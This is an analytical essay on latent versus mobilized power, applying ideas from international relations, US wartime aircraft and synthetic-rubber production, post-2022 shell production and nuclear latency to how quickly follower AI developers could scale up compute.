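# Latent and mobilized AI power: how fast followers could scale up

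## Latent power, mobilized power and what they mean for AI developers

Latent power is the resources that an actor could turn into usable capability but has not yet. Mobilized power is capability that the actor has built and staffed and can use now. Scholars of international relations drew this distinction to compare states. For example, a rich country with a small army has plenty of latent power but little mobilized power. The distinction also applies to companies and governments that develop artificial intelligence, because a developer can own a good AI model without being able to use it on a large scale.

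Suppose two developers finish equally good models in the same month, and each model needs eight chips to run one copy. The first developer has 800,000 chips available for this and the second has 40,000, so the first can run 100,000 copies and the second 5,000. A test comparing single copies would show no difference, but the first developer has twenty times the workforce for work that many copies can share, such as searching software for security flaws. How much that lead matters depends on how quickly the second developer could get another 760,000 chips, along with the electricity and people to run them.

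### Why Mearsheimer counts wealth and armies separately

The political scientist John Mearsheimer gave the distinction its best-known form in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). In the chapter *Wealth and Power*, he defines latent power as the social and economic ingredients of military power, chiefly wealth and population. He defines military power as mostly the army, plus the air and naval forces that support it, because he thinks armies decide great-power wars. He measures latent power by wealth alone, reasoning that only a large population can produce great wealth, so a measure of wealth already reflects population.

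Mearsheimer counts only "mobilizable wealth", the part a government can spend on its forces. Britain and Russia had similar gross national products (GNP) between 1815 and 1914, but Russian peasants ate much of what they grew, which left the state little surplus, and Russian industry was too weak to make modern weapons in large numbers. From 1914 through 1917, Germany made 280,000 machine guns and Russia made 28,000. For the years from 1816 to 1960, Mearsheimer therefore replaces GNP with an index that gives equal weight to iron and steel production and to energy consumption. A company's market value is likely to mislead about its AI power in the same way if the company cannot turn that value into chips.

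Even a good measure of latent power does not show how much force a state has ready. Mearsheimer first cites Cold War alliances. The United States was far richer than the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1955, yet Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan all sided with it. If they had feared wealth, they should have sided with the Soviets. Ideology could also explain their choices, so this evidence is suggestive at best. His production figures are stronger evidence. By 1942 Germany had overrun much of the Soviet Union's industry and had more than three times its economic might, yet that year the Soviets built 24,446 tanks and the Germans 9,200.

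Mearsheimer attributes the gap mainly to Soviet efficiency, since the Soviets had organized their economy for mass production and the Germans had not. Greater sacrifice does not explain it, because Germany was devoting 63% of its national income to defense and the Soviet Union 61%. States also differ in how much of their wealth they try to convert into military power. Britain held close to 70% of the European great powers' wealth between 1840 and 1860 but kept a small army, because it would have struggled to project a large one across the Channel. States also differ in which forces they buy. Britain spent disproportionately on its navy, which could guard trade but was of little use for conquering France.

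### Knorr on the time it takes

Mearsheimer's account is mostly about quantities, while Klaus Knorr, who worked on the same problem decades earlier, paid more attention to time. Knorr's *War Potential of Nations* (1956) divided a country's latent strength into economic capacity, the will to fight and the administrative skill of its government. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Military Power Potential*, he distinguished forces ready for immediate use from a nation's ability to produce more of them, and added that resources count only to the extent that there is an opportunity to mobilize them.

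Knorr argued that in a crisis, the value of a country's potential comes mostly from how fast it can be converted into military power. That speed depends on how close the country's resources already are to the form its forces need (men with previous military training, factories whose civilian products resemble military ones) and on how readily workers and plants can switch from one product to another. Before 1945, countries usually had time to convert. Germany's output of combat munitions in 1939 was only a fifth of what it reached in 1944. Nuclear weapons and long-range rockets removed that time, because the decisive blows of an all-out nuclear war would come within days and would also wreck the factories.

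Knorr thought many analysts went too far in concluding that war potential was obsolete, because it still decided who could sustain an arms race or a long non-nuclear war. He also noticed that starting to mobilize reveals a nation's intentions and can work as a threat. Both points apply to AI. A follower's reserves matter a great deal if the contest lasts years but very little if it ends in weeks, and a follower that begins to mobilize may change the leader's behavior before adding any capacity.

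The will and administrative skill to mobilize resources are easy to forget because nobody can count them. *The War Ledger*, a study of major wars by A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler, found that predicting the winner required measuring both each side's resources and how well its political system could mobilize them. An AI follower with a huge budget also has trouble mobilizing its resources if its procurement office is slow.

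### Balancing, alone or together

Kenneth Waltz, who founded neorealism with *Theory of International Politics* (1979), described two ways for states to respond to a stronger one. Internal balancing means building up one's own strength, and external balancing means forming or strengthening alliances. An AI follower can balance internally by buying chips and hiring researchers, or externally by joining forces with other followers, for instance by pooling, which means using several owners' computing power for one project.

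Parent and Rosato (2015), in *Balancing in Neorealism*, found that over the past two centuries great powers typically avoided balancing through alliances but consistently armed themselves and copied their rivals' military advances. This is evidence against any plan that relies on followers joining forces. However, the finding covers only great powers, and a middle power that cannot build enough computing power alone may be unable to balance internally.

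Waltz and Mearsheimer disagree about what the strongest state will do with its lead. Mearsheimer expects great powers to keep gaining at their rivals' expense until they dominate their region. Waltz expects them to settle for enough power to be safe. Because the two theorists start from much the same premises, Snyder (2002), in *Mearsheimer's World*, traced the dispute to an unstated assumption about how highly states value security. For AI, the dispute bears on how hard a leader would press its advantage. The distinction between latent and mobilized power does not depend on Mearsheimer's gloomy view of states' motives.

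### An objection to counting resources

David Baldwin's *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) raises a more basic difficulty. It discusses "the paradox of unrealized power", the embarrassing frequency with which supposedly weak countries get their way against strong ones. Baldwin thought analysts excused themselves too easily when they blamed the strong country for lacking the skill or will to use its resources, because those resources were often wrong for the task, like a good bridge hand in a poker game. Bombers with nuclear weapons may deter a nuclear attack but be useless for rescuing a captured ship. Money converts easily into almost any economic good, but political resources are far less liquid, and some become liabilities when the task changes. Baldwin therefore argued that nobody can call something a power resource without specifying who is trying to get whom to do what.

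Later events gave the worry some support. Tellis and colleagues pointed out in *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age* (2000) that some aggregate indicators had classed the Soviet Union and Iraq as relatively significant powers. In 1991, the Soviet Union broke up and Iraq lost a war in weeks.

Mearsheimer directs his reply at Robert Dahl, whose work Baldwin builds on and who defined power as getting others to do what they otherwise would not. If power means success, Mearsheimer says, nobody can assess the balance of power before a conflict is over. The definition would also imply, oddly, that Russia was the stronger power all along in 1812, when Napoleon invaded with 449,000 front-line troops against Russia's 211,000 and lost because of distance, weather, disease and a clever Russian retreat. And if power and outcomes are the same thing, we can't explain how one leads to the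 other.

This is a good defense of counting resources, but Baldwin's narrower demand is still reasonable: whoever counts resources should say what they are for. Baldwin compared this to asking whether an architect has enough materials, which is easier to answer if we know whether the plan is for a birdhouse or a cathedral. A hundred thousand AI chips might be plenty for defending a government's networks but far too few to match the leader's research program.

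### From armies to chips

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training is the computation that sets them. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) describes it as a one-time job that takes weeks to months on tens of thousands of high-end chips and produces a fixed file of weights. Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time a user asks a question or an AI agent takes a step. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish their weights ("open weights"), so a rival can start from a strong model without paying to train one.

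Both jobs use computing power, usually called compute. Developers own many kinds of chip, so analysts measure the total in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a data-center chip from 2022, so a chip that does the relevant arithmetic twice as fast counts as two. The conversion is rough because memory and the links between chips also limit how fast a model runs.

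With these terms the military distinction translates fairly directly.

| Latent power | Mobilized power | What the conversion takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights in storage | Copies of the model doing work | Enough suitable chips, and software to run the model on them |
| Chips busy with other work | Chips running the model in question | Giving up the other work and moving the software over |
| Money | Installed chips and paid staff | Sellers with stock, contracts, delivery |
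| Electricity generation | Powered and cooled data centers | Grid connections, transformers, construction |
| Researchers and engineers one could recruit | Research teams at work | Hiring, then time to learn the code and the hardware |

The last step in mobilization is putting systems into use. If a ministry has a model running in a data center but has not connected it to any of its records or trained anyone to rely on it, the ministry has mobilized little beyond some inference.

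A developer with many chips may not run many copies of its model, for reasons similar to those that can leave a rich country with a small army. A cloud company may own an enormous number of chips but rent most of them to others, much as Victorian Britain chose not to turn its wealth into divisions. Two developers with identical chips can also run different numbers of copies because one has a model that needs less computing power, often achieved through distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. How the chips are connected matters too. A big training run needs thousands of closely linked chips, whereas *Separating Intelligence from Inference* notes that a model of up to about 70 billion weights, suitably compressed, can run on a single device. The largest models need several linked chips per copy, but chips scattered over many sites can still provide a large inference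 capacity even when they would be awkward to train on.

Chips already in use for training are probably the quickest reserve to mobilize. Any developer, including the leader, can halt a training run and use the same machines for inference, though this delays its next model. Estimates of the size of this reserve vary widely. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) reports that training recently took nearly 70% of AI data-center capacity, while *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a ratio of training to inference of roughly one to four. A complete switch would more than triple inference capacity for a developer that matches the first figure, but add only a quarter for one that matches the second.

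Regulators have mostly measured the computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations in training. Such a threshold doesn't show whether the model's owner can run a hundred copies or a million. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* warns that leaving out inference risks underestimating a model's effect on the world.

The most similar published idea is a proposal for Europe. In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) argue that European states should aim for "AI latency", by analogy with countries that could build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly but have not. Europe would keep the ability to produce a "good enough" substitute if it lost access to the best American and Chinese models, but would not try to match them. The proposal calls for shared datasets and compute,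 a pool of skilled people, a permanent program to distill and adapt open-weight models, and governments practiced in switching model suppliers. It also calls for an agreed trigger, because Ward-Jackson and McBride expect that without one a coalition would argue while the crisis continued.

That last item is the modern equivalent of Knorr's will and administrative skill, and discussions of chips tend to skip it. But Ward-Jackson and McBride are mainly designing insurance against being cut off. A substitute that keeps public services running might do nothing to hold back a rival with a far larger fleet of better models. Ward-Jackson and McBride also don't specify how fast "rapidly" would have to be.

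### Mobilization time

Mobilization time is the time an actor needs to turn latent power into a stated amount of mobilized power. Requiring a stated amount answers Baldwin's objection, because anyone who uses the term must say what the power is for and how much the task requires.

Call the required amount *x*, and let *t*ᵢ(*x*) be the time needed to obtain enough of input *i*: weights, chips, electricity, staff and so on. If the actor can pursue every input at once, then

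*T*(*x*) = max *t*ᵢ(*x*),

so the mobilization time equals the time of the slowest necessary input. Where one step has to wait for another, as when chips sit in crates until the building has power, the times along the longest chain of steps add up instead.

In a hypothetical example, a follower wants 200,000 H100e to run a model whose weights anyone can download. Obtaining the weights takes a day, hiring the engineers three months, delivery of the chips eight months and a grid connection eighteen months. *T* is eighteen months because the grid connection takes longest. Paying double to hire the engineers in six weeks does not shorten *T*. Bringing in gas turbines that cut the wait for electricity to five months reduces *T* to eight months, the time needed to deliver the chips. If the follower needs only 10,000 H100e and can rent them in data centers that already have power, it may be ready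 as soon as it has the staff.

The slowest input therefore depends on the actor as well as the size of the target. In late 2025, Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* described China and the United States as having opposite bottlenecks. China could keep adding power plants but could not get enough advanced chips under export controls. American firms had the chips but were running into the limits of the electricity grid. A single estimate of how long it takes to scale up AI would be wrong for at least one of the two countries.

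Parity with the leader is also harder to reach because the leader keeps building. If the leader's capacity doubles while the follower mobilizes, a follower that reaches its original target on schedule will have only half the capacity it now needs.

### The claim about fast followers

The worry that one actor will pull far ahead centers on takeoff, a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities grow far faster than before. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers whether the first to reach superintelligence would gain a weapon able to disable an enemy's command systems, and quotes a comparison with the conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs. It also considers whether an advantage could come through faster science and industrial growth. According to a paper from OpenAI, general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have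 often moved the balance of power more than particular weapons have. A decisive weapon might leave followers only weeks to respond, while an economic lead would probably take years to become overwhelming, though a fast enough takeoff would shorten that.

On the optimistic view, fast followers will prevent any one actor from dominating. Models of similar quality appear soon after the leader's, and several actors hold large reserves of money and chips, so a leader that tried to exploit its position would face others able to oppose it. This restraint is sometimes called a multipolar check.

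There is some evidence for this in the quality of models. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) compared the best models overall with the best available at a fixed price of $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write). The gap between the two groups had narrowed considerably on MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice exam. Scores bunch together as they near the maximum, so the models have probably converged less than the results suggest. More importantly, the comparison covers only what one copy can do at a given price, so it would show no difference between the two developers with 100,000 and 5,000 copies.

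So the optimistic claim requires more than several developers having good models, and it could fail in two ways. First, followers could mobilize too late. Takeoff time is the time from the start of the acceleration until nobody can contest the leader's advantage. If a follower's mobilization time is longer than this, its latent power, like Knorr's steelworks in a nuclear war, can't be converted in time to matter. Second, followers could be able to mobilize in time and still not restrain the leader. The leader may doubt that its rivals would accept the burden of mobilizing, or may not notice how quickly they could do it. The followers may each wait for another to act, or decide that they would do better as the leader's customers.

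## Wartime production: American aircraft and rubber in the 1940s, artillery shells since 2022

American industry in the Second World War is the usual evidence that a rich country can mobilize quickly. The United States built about 2,200 military aircraft in 1939 and more than 96,000 in 1944, and it created a synthetic rubber industry within about two years of losing most of its natural rubber. Since 2022, however, the United States and Europe have struggled to make enough artillery shells for Ukraine, although they are far richer than in 1940 and a shell is much simpler than a bomber. So something besides wealth must have made wartime production fast.

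### Aircraft

The Aerospace Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1953* (1953) gives American military output for each year:

| Year | Military aircraft | Airframe weight (million pounds, without spares) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1939 | 2,195 | 10.1 |
| 1940 | 6,019 | 23.1 |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 81.4 |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 275.9 |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 654.7 |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 962.4 |

Weight is the better measure, because nearly half of the planes built in 1940 were trainers, while by 1944 most were fighters and bombers. It more than tripled in both 1941 and 1942. (The often-quoted total of 26,277 aircraft for 1941 includes civil planes.)

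This growth began well before the United States entered the war in December 1941, and foreign governments paid for much of its first stage. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces, reports that Britain and France ordered more than 1,500 American planes between the spring of 1938 and September 1939. The US Army's air arm ordered 435 in fiscal year 1939, according to *Production Planning and Organization*, another chapter of the same history. By the fall of 1940, Britain planned to buy more than 14,000 planes.

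The British and French governments paid for factories as well as planes. By February 1941 they had committed $123 million to plant extensions and faster production, and their orders had roughly quadrupled the country's capacity to make aircraft engines. Most of that increase came before the large American program of June 1940. The official history estimates that their money brought peak production forward by as much as a year. The estimate is a historian's judgment, not a calculation, but it fits the growth in factory floor space from 9.5 million square feet in January 1939 to 25.5 million two years later.

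On May 16, 1940, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes, about as many as the country had built since the Wright brothers. Aircraft companies refused to sign contracts for most of that summer. Congress had cut their permitted profit to 8% of cost, and they feared that a short emergency would leave them with expensive factories and nothing to build in them. Seven weeks after Congress voted $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for 33. In October Congress replaced the profit limit with a tax on excess profits and let companies write off new plants over five years. Private investment still fell short, and the government provided 89% of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945.

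None of the new combat-aircraft plants authorized since June 1940 had produced a plane by the day of Pearl Harbor, and none reached full production before 1943. Production in the first year of the war came mainly from older plants that had been extended. On average, a new assembly plant took 31 months from the start of construction to full operation, including 18 months to the first acceptable plane. Expanding a working plant took about 21 months.

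Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan, the most famous of the new factories, was slower than average. A *Chronology* of the plant and its workers' housing dates the groundbreaking to April 18, 1941, the first B-24 bomber to September 10, 1942, and peak production to March 1944, when Ford was finishing a bomber every 63 minutes. The first plane therefore took 17 months and full output took 35. Military records in *Aircraft and Equipment* list 24 bombers from Willow Run in 1942, 1,291 in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944. Sources differ slightly on the best month. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* lists 453 planes in April 1944, while the official history puts the peak at 428 in August.

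Ford had trouble adapting car methods to building a bomber at Willow Run, and it had put the plant where there was too little housing. In August 1942 state police evicted workers camping nearby. A year later the Army was so worried about missed deliveries that its procurement command suggested taking over the plant's management. By June 1943 the plant lacked experience rather than workers, since employment peaked at 42,506 that month and then fell by a third over the next year while output rose steeply.

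American industry had unused capacity to draw on. In 1938 most aircraft plants worked little more than one shift and built fewer than 4,000 planes, civil and military. Planners believed the same plants could make 15,000 military planes a year, which the official history considers too optimistic because military planes are heavier. The car industry was a larger reserve. In December 1940 the union leader Walter Reuther proposed using the half of its capacity that he thought was idle to make 500 fighters a day. Car companies replied that only 10 or 15% of their machine tools (which cut and shape metal parts) could be converted, but by June 1942, 66% were doing war work.

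No car company wanted to convert its factories while its competitors went on selling cars. Large-scale conversion therefore started only after Pearl Harbor, when the government banned the production of passenger cars from the end of January 1942. Even then, converting a car-engine factory to full production of aircraft engines took about 23 months, the same as building a new engine plant, because the special machinery took that long to make.

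The main bottleneck changed over the years. *The Production Record*, also from the official history, describes shortages of machine tools from 1940 through 1942. A bomber plant in Omaha had only half its tools on the day it was supposed to be fully equipped. Aluminum was the next serious shortage, lasting until the summer of 1943. By then the country had more factory space than it could use, and the remaining delay was in getting new plants to work properly. Companies that had employed an average of 3,500 people in 1938 had to find managers and engineers for more than 100,000. With practice, Boeing's Seattle plant reduced the labor needed for a B-17 bomber from 35,400 hours in January 1943 to 18,600 a year later.

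The United States started with good aircraft designs, a small industry that built planes largely by hand, and a huge car industry. The moving assembly lines, most of the factory space and about two million of the workers were new. Machine tools were probably the slowest input to scale up until 1942, and management experience after that.

### Synthetic rubber

Rubber is a harder case because the United States had much less production to expand. Before the war it used roughly 600,000 tons a year, nearly all of it natural. IPWatchdog's *Evolution of Technology* (2016) puts the synthetic share in 1940 at 0.4%. According to PSLC, a teaching site on polymers, Japan's advance then cut the country off from nine-tenths of the world's rubber-producing countries. *Technical Reports and Standards*, a Library of Congress page, says 114,000 tons left the Far East for the United States before Singapore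 fell. At the prewar rate, that was just over two months' supply.

The United States did have a process for making synthetic rubber. In *Synthetic Rubber*, the economist Solo (1959) explained to a Senate subcommittee that the German chemical cartel I.G. Farben had developed Buna S, a synthetic rubber good enough for tires, made from butadiene and styrene. Standard Oil of New Jersey held a minority share in the process through research agreements from the 1920s. When war broke out in Europe, the partners split up and Standard received the American rights. One of its executives had already offered help to the Army and Navy Munitions Board in January 1939 and found that it had no plan for losing its supply of natural rubber. Chemical, oil and tire companies brought the government preliminary plant designs in August 1940, but little capacity existed when Japan attacked sixteen months later.

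The government then financed new plants through its Rubber Reserve Company and owned them, while private firms ran them for their costs plus a fixed fee. Output of the main product, the government's version of Buna S, was a few hundred tons in 1941 and under 4,000 in 1942. It rose to about 180,000 tons in 1943, 670,000 in 1944 and 720,000 in 1945. By 1944 the new plants were making more rubber than the country had used in a typical prewar year.

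Rival companies had to share patents for this to work. Standard Oil and the four largest tire makers agreed to exchange technical information, and further agreements in 1942 covered butadiene, styrene and mixing the finished rubber. In 1943 Standard gave the government a free license to its Buna S patents and let the government extend the license to any company that shared its own patents. A new operator could therefore take over a complicated plant without months of negotiation.

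The sharing was less effective at spreading the best methods. For butadiene, the government paid each producer a flat royalty of one-eighth of a cent per pound, and companies whose processes others used could claim a part of it. Solo pointed out that a firm that adopted a rival's better process risked losing royalties and didn't gain from lower costs, because the government was covering them. Outsiders had to request data through one part-time adviser, and they had to know already that the data existed.

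Butadiene was the slowest input. In July 1942 Thurman Arnold, the government's chief antitrust lawyer, reported that Goodyear and Goodrich had completed plants that could run at only 10% of capacity because they lacked butadiene. Arnold was attacking the program's managers and had reason to dwell on its failures, but output in 1942 was tiny, which supports his claim. Planners had first chosen to make butadiene from petroleum, which some experts worried would interfere with aviation fuel production. It could also be made from alcohol, though Jesse Jones, the official in charge, later admitted he had not known this. A Senate committee got alcohol added to the plans in the spring of 1942, and most of the butadiene in the program's early period was made from it.

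In August 1942 Roosevelt appointed a committee under the financier Bernard Baruch to sort out the troubled synthetic rubber program. The committee complained that the program, which cost more than $600 million, had no independent technical staff. But it also told the government to stop redesigning it and "bull the present program through". That was probably right, since by then switching to a better plan would have lost more time than it saved.

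### Artillery shells since 2022

The standard heavy howitzers of NATO countries fire 155 mm shells, which are forged steel bodies filled with explosive. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American plants were making about 14,000 a month. An Estonian government paper of early 2023 estimated European output at 20,000 to 25,000 a month, which was less than Ukraine alone could fire.

The US Army raised its target in steps to 100,000 shells a month by late 2025. Production reached about 28,000 a month in the fall of 2023 and about 40,000 in the fall of 2024. It was still around 40,000 in the summer of 2025, when the Army postponed the target to 2026. The European Union promised in March 2023 to send Ukraine a million shells within a year and delivered roughly half of them by the deadline. The European Commission said in January 2024 that EU industry could make a million shells a year,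 and set a goal of two million by the end of 2025. These figures are for capacity, and actual deliveries can be much lower.

Rheinmetall, Europe's largest artillery shell maker, broke ground on a new factory at Unterlüß in northern Germany in February 2024 and opened it in August 2025. The company planned to make 25,000 shells there in 2025, 140,000 in 2026 and 350,000 a year from 2027. If it keeps to that schedule, it will have taken about as long to reach full production as Ford did at Willow Run.

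The shell designs already existed, as did a few old plants sized for peacetime orders, but several inputs needed for higher output were missing. The United States had made no TNT since 1986, and the Kentucky plant it ordered in November 2024 is not due until 2028. Europe was short of both explosives and propellant powder, which received nearly three-quarters of the €500 million ammunition fund that the European Commission allocated in March 2024. Machinery also caused delays. A new plant for shell bodies in Mesquite, Texas, opened in May 2024 with equipment from the Turkish firm Repkon, but its production lines fell behind schedule.

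Late contracts delayed everything else. Shell makers feared, as aircraft makers had in 1940, that the war would end and leave them with useless factories. Germany did not sign its largest order with Rheinmetall, worth up to €8.5 billion, until June 2024, more than two years into the war. Explosives are probably the slowest physical input, but a TNT plant ordered in the spring of 2022 on the same four-year schedule would have been ready in 2026.

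### Do rich economies mobilize quickly?

How long the American aircraft buildup took depends heavily on the starting date used. Production peaked in March 1944, which was 27 months after Pearl Harbor, but 46 months after Roosevelt's call for 50,000 planes and nearly six years after the first big British orders. An average assembly plant begun in the week of Pearl Harbor would have reached full operation in July 1944, after the peak. Without the early start, almost all of the output of 1943 would have had to come from older plants and their extensions.

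The growth of American aircraft production in the 1940s depended more on idle workers than on idle factories. Extra shifts helped in 1940 and 1941, but floor space grew more than eighteenfold between January 1939 and December 1943, so most of the planes were made in new buildings. An article in Air Force/Space Digest's *Airpower Lessons of World War II* (1965) makes a similar point, that the industry had no mass-production system ready to start. About one American worker in seven was unemployed in 1940, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (1944) counted about 2.1 million aircraft workers at the peak, up from fewer than 100,000 in January 1940.

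Government direction was decisive in both wartime cases, mainly because it came with money and bans. Before the war the Army had surveyed some 20,000 factories and earmarked about half for particular munitions, but the plans proved nearly useless once orders arrived. Production changed when the government bought the plants, assumed the companies' risk of surplus capacity and stopped the manufacture of cars.

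Synthetic rubber is the best evidence against putting too much weight on an early start. The United States had built almost no plants before Pearl Harbor, and about two years later it had a large industry. But the chemistry was ready, the oil and chemical companies already knew how to run similar plants, and the government was willing to pay for everything. A country that also had to invent the process would have needed much longer.

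Shell production grew more slowly without these advantages. American aircraft output grew eightfold between 1940 and 1942, whereas shell output roughly tripled in the two and a half years after the invasion of Ukraine. The comparison is imperfect because the United States was preparing for its own war in 1940 and supplying another country's after 2022. A government that had banned car production in 2022 would surely have had more shells. Still, wealth adds little to military production if a government is unwilling to redirect it. In March 2024 CNN reported NATO estimates that Russia was producing about three million shells a year, against 1.2 million for the United States and Europe together. The Russian number may include refurbished shells, but Russia's economy is also many times smaller.

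### What carries over to chips and data centers

Shortages of essential inputs will limit an AI follower just as they limited wartime planners. Tire companies had finished rubber plants but no butadiene to process, and an AI developer can have a hall full of chips without enough electricity to run them. Chip makers, like aircraft makers in 1940, will also hesitate to build for a boom that may end. A government or rich company that guarantees purchases in advance may therefore save more time than one that spends heavily after a crisis starts.

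The British and French orders suggest another way to prepare. The US Army accepted delays in deliveries of its own planes because foreign customers were paying for factories it could use afterward. Similarly, customers who rent chips from a cloud company pay for capacity that the company may be able to take back for its own models, if its contracts allow.

Followers also have to choose between quantity and the newest design. According to the official history, freezing the aircraft models of 1940 for mass production might have been disastrous. The Army instead mass-produced basic models and altered them at special centers, which at their peak employed more than 45,000 people. Making improvements after production is much easier in AI, because a developer can load a better model onto chips it already has. But the chips themselves can't be upgraded, so a follower that buys many at once is committed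 to that generation.

The wartime comparison does not hold for converting civilian factories. Knorr thought mobilization was quick where civilian plants already resembled military ones. Car engines and aircraft engines are both precisely machined metal, yet the conversion took nearly two years. An advanced chip plant needs extremely clean rooms, hundreds of exact processing steps and lithography machines to print the circuits, none of which a car factory has. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the lithography machines for the most advanced chips. Sharing patents would not help much, because much of the skill lies in tuning the process over years. Chip plants also can't add a night shift, because they normally run around the clock. Chinese-style state direction can provide land, power and money, but it can't quickly provide the lithography machines.

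Data centers are much closer to the wartime pattern. They need a large building, cooling and a strong electrical connection, and an old factory may already have some of these. xAI, for example, put its Colossus 1 data center in a former appliance factory.

Once chips are installed, mobilization can be far faster than it was in the 1940s. Converting an aircraft plant to a different type of plane and reaching full production took 28 months on average. A developer can switch a chip from one model to another in hours or days if the software is ready, and the ten-thousandth copy of a model takes no more labor than the first. A follower that owns or can rent enough chips therefore has a much easier task than Ford had at Willow Run, but the task is harder than Ford's if the follower must first build chip factories.

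## Nuclear latency: states that could build a bomb but have not

Nuclear latency is the capacity to build nuclear weapons in a country that has not built any. Political scientists have studied it more closely than any other power that stays latent. American car companies affected the Second World War through the engines and tanks they delivered, whereas Japan, Iran and others have sought protection or concessions through their ability to build weapons they do not have. Their record is the best evidence on whether unmobilized power can restrain anyone, and the same question applies to AI followers.

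### What Japan has and what it would still need

A nuclear weapon requires fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium), a device to detonate it, and a missile or plane to carry it. The political scientist Fuhrmann (2024), in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, considers the material by far the hardest part. A country can get it by enriching uranium, which raises its share of the isotope U-235, or by reprocessing used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. Both processes have civilian uses, so the Nonproliferation Treaty allows them under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

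Japan has nuclear power stations, an enrichment plant and about 44 tonnes of plutonium. Britain and France store most of the plutonium, but the nearly nine tonnes in Japan would be enough for about a thousand bombs at the IAEA's planning figure of 8 kg each. Japan also builds solid-fuel space rockets, which have much in common with ballistic missiles.

To build a bomb, Japan would have to remove plutonium from international inspection, turn it into metal, and design and test the explosives that compress it. It would then need a warhead small enough for a missile. The government would also have to overcome strong public opposition and risk its alliance with the United States. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Japan could make a crude device within a year. Some other analysts put the time at under six months, and others at around two years. These mobilization times are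 for one crude bomb, and an arsenal able to survive an attack would take much longer.

A working enrichment or reprocessing plant saves a lot of time. Of 18 countries that tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges, only seven succeeded, and they took an average of 15 years to build a large plant, with Iran taking 21. A rich country in a hurry can be faster. The United States had made little progress on fissile material at the time of Pearl Harbor, but it had a bomb less than four years later.

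### How an unbuilt bomb could influence anyone

Fuhrmann distinguishes three ways this could work. In deterrence by proliferation, a state threatens to arm itself if others provoke it. In deterrence by delayed attack, it threatens to finish a bomb during the conflict and then use it. The Yugoslav general Ivan Kukoč made such a threat in 1977, warning that an attack on his country would lead it to build nuclear weapons and would start a world war. Deterrence by doubt works if rivals can't be sure the state is still unarmed. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the coalition's commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that Iraq might already have a bomb to use on his troops.

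Many leaders have believed in latent deterrence. In a recorded UCLA talk, *Influence Without Arms* (2024), Fuhrmann quoted a secret 1978 Brazilian document stating that latency increased the country's bargaining power. Two former Japanese defense ministers described their country's nuclear capacity as a deterrent. Before North Korea's first nuclear test, officials there told Americans touring its plutonium facilities that they had now seen "our deterrent", although the visitors had seen no weapons. These statements show only what the states with latent capacity believed, and their rivals may have been less impressed.

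A rival has good reasons to discount a state's ability to build a bomb. Building one takes time, which an attacker could use to win the war or destroy the program. Even an attacking leader who expects the state to arm eventually may not care much, since that leader may have left office by then. Arming is also expensive and invites sanctions, so a threat to do it over something minor isn't credible. For example, when Russian military planes briefly entered Japanese airspace in 2006, Russia had little reason to fear that Japan would build a bomb in response.

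### Testing the claim

Testing whether latency deters requires a list of latent states. *Almost Nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) presents a dataset of 253 entries covering the known enrichment and reprocessing facilities built between 1939 and 2012, from a small laboratory in Algeria to commercial plants. Early, inconclusive analysis suggested that latent states start more conflicts than other states, perhaps because they feel protected. The dataset may omit secret plants, especially recent ones. It also counts facilities rather than estimating how long a state would need to build a bomb, so a country with excellent engineers but no such facility counts as having no latency.

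Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, compared several measures of latency with a range of military and bargaining outcomes. They concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence", and they expected it to do Iran more harm than good. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because countries with dangerous enemies have more reason to seek latency and would face more coercion anyway. An average can also hide opposite effects in different countries. Whitlark and Mehta (2019) still wrote that very little was known about latency.

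Fuhrmann's book *Influence without Arms* (2024) looks for those opposite effects using data on about 250 sites in 33 countries. It separates restrained programs, which keep the option of a bomb open, from unrestrained ones, which race to build one. According to Lodgaard's review of the book, 13 of the countries only ever produced laboratory quantities of fissile material, ten could make enough for at least one bomb, and another ten built nuclear weapons.

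One of the book's tests follows pairs of rival states from 1946 to 2010 and measures how similarly they voted at the United Nations. The method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change in similarity after one rival becomes latent and subtracts the change over the same years in comparable pairs where neither did:

effect = (after − before, new latent state) − (after − before, no new latent state).

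This controls for fixed differences between the pairs, such as a long-standing border dispute, but not for other changes that happened when the plant opened, such as a new government. According to the UCLA talk, similarity rose by 8 to 12% over at least the first six years if the program was restrained, and fell by 10 to 32% if it was racing for a bomb.

A state gives up little by changing its UN votes, so voting more like a rival is weak evidence that anyone was deterred. Fuhrmann (2024) therefore also examined fatal military disputes, international crises and deployments of American troops in *Reaping Rewards*, a chapter of the same book. Restrained latent states had fewer crises, and those allied with the United States eventually received more American troops. States racing for a bomb deterred conflict much less reliably and ran a significant risk of preventive attack.

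The distinction between restrained and racing programs probably explains much of the disagreement with Mehta and Whitlark, but it is the weakest part of the data. Fuhrmann classified programs by what each state was doing, but deterrence depends on what the state's rivals believed it was doing. He acknowledged this in the UCLA talk, noting that even Israeli officials disagreed about Iran's intentions. He also said he considered the statistics secondary to his 20 case studies.

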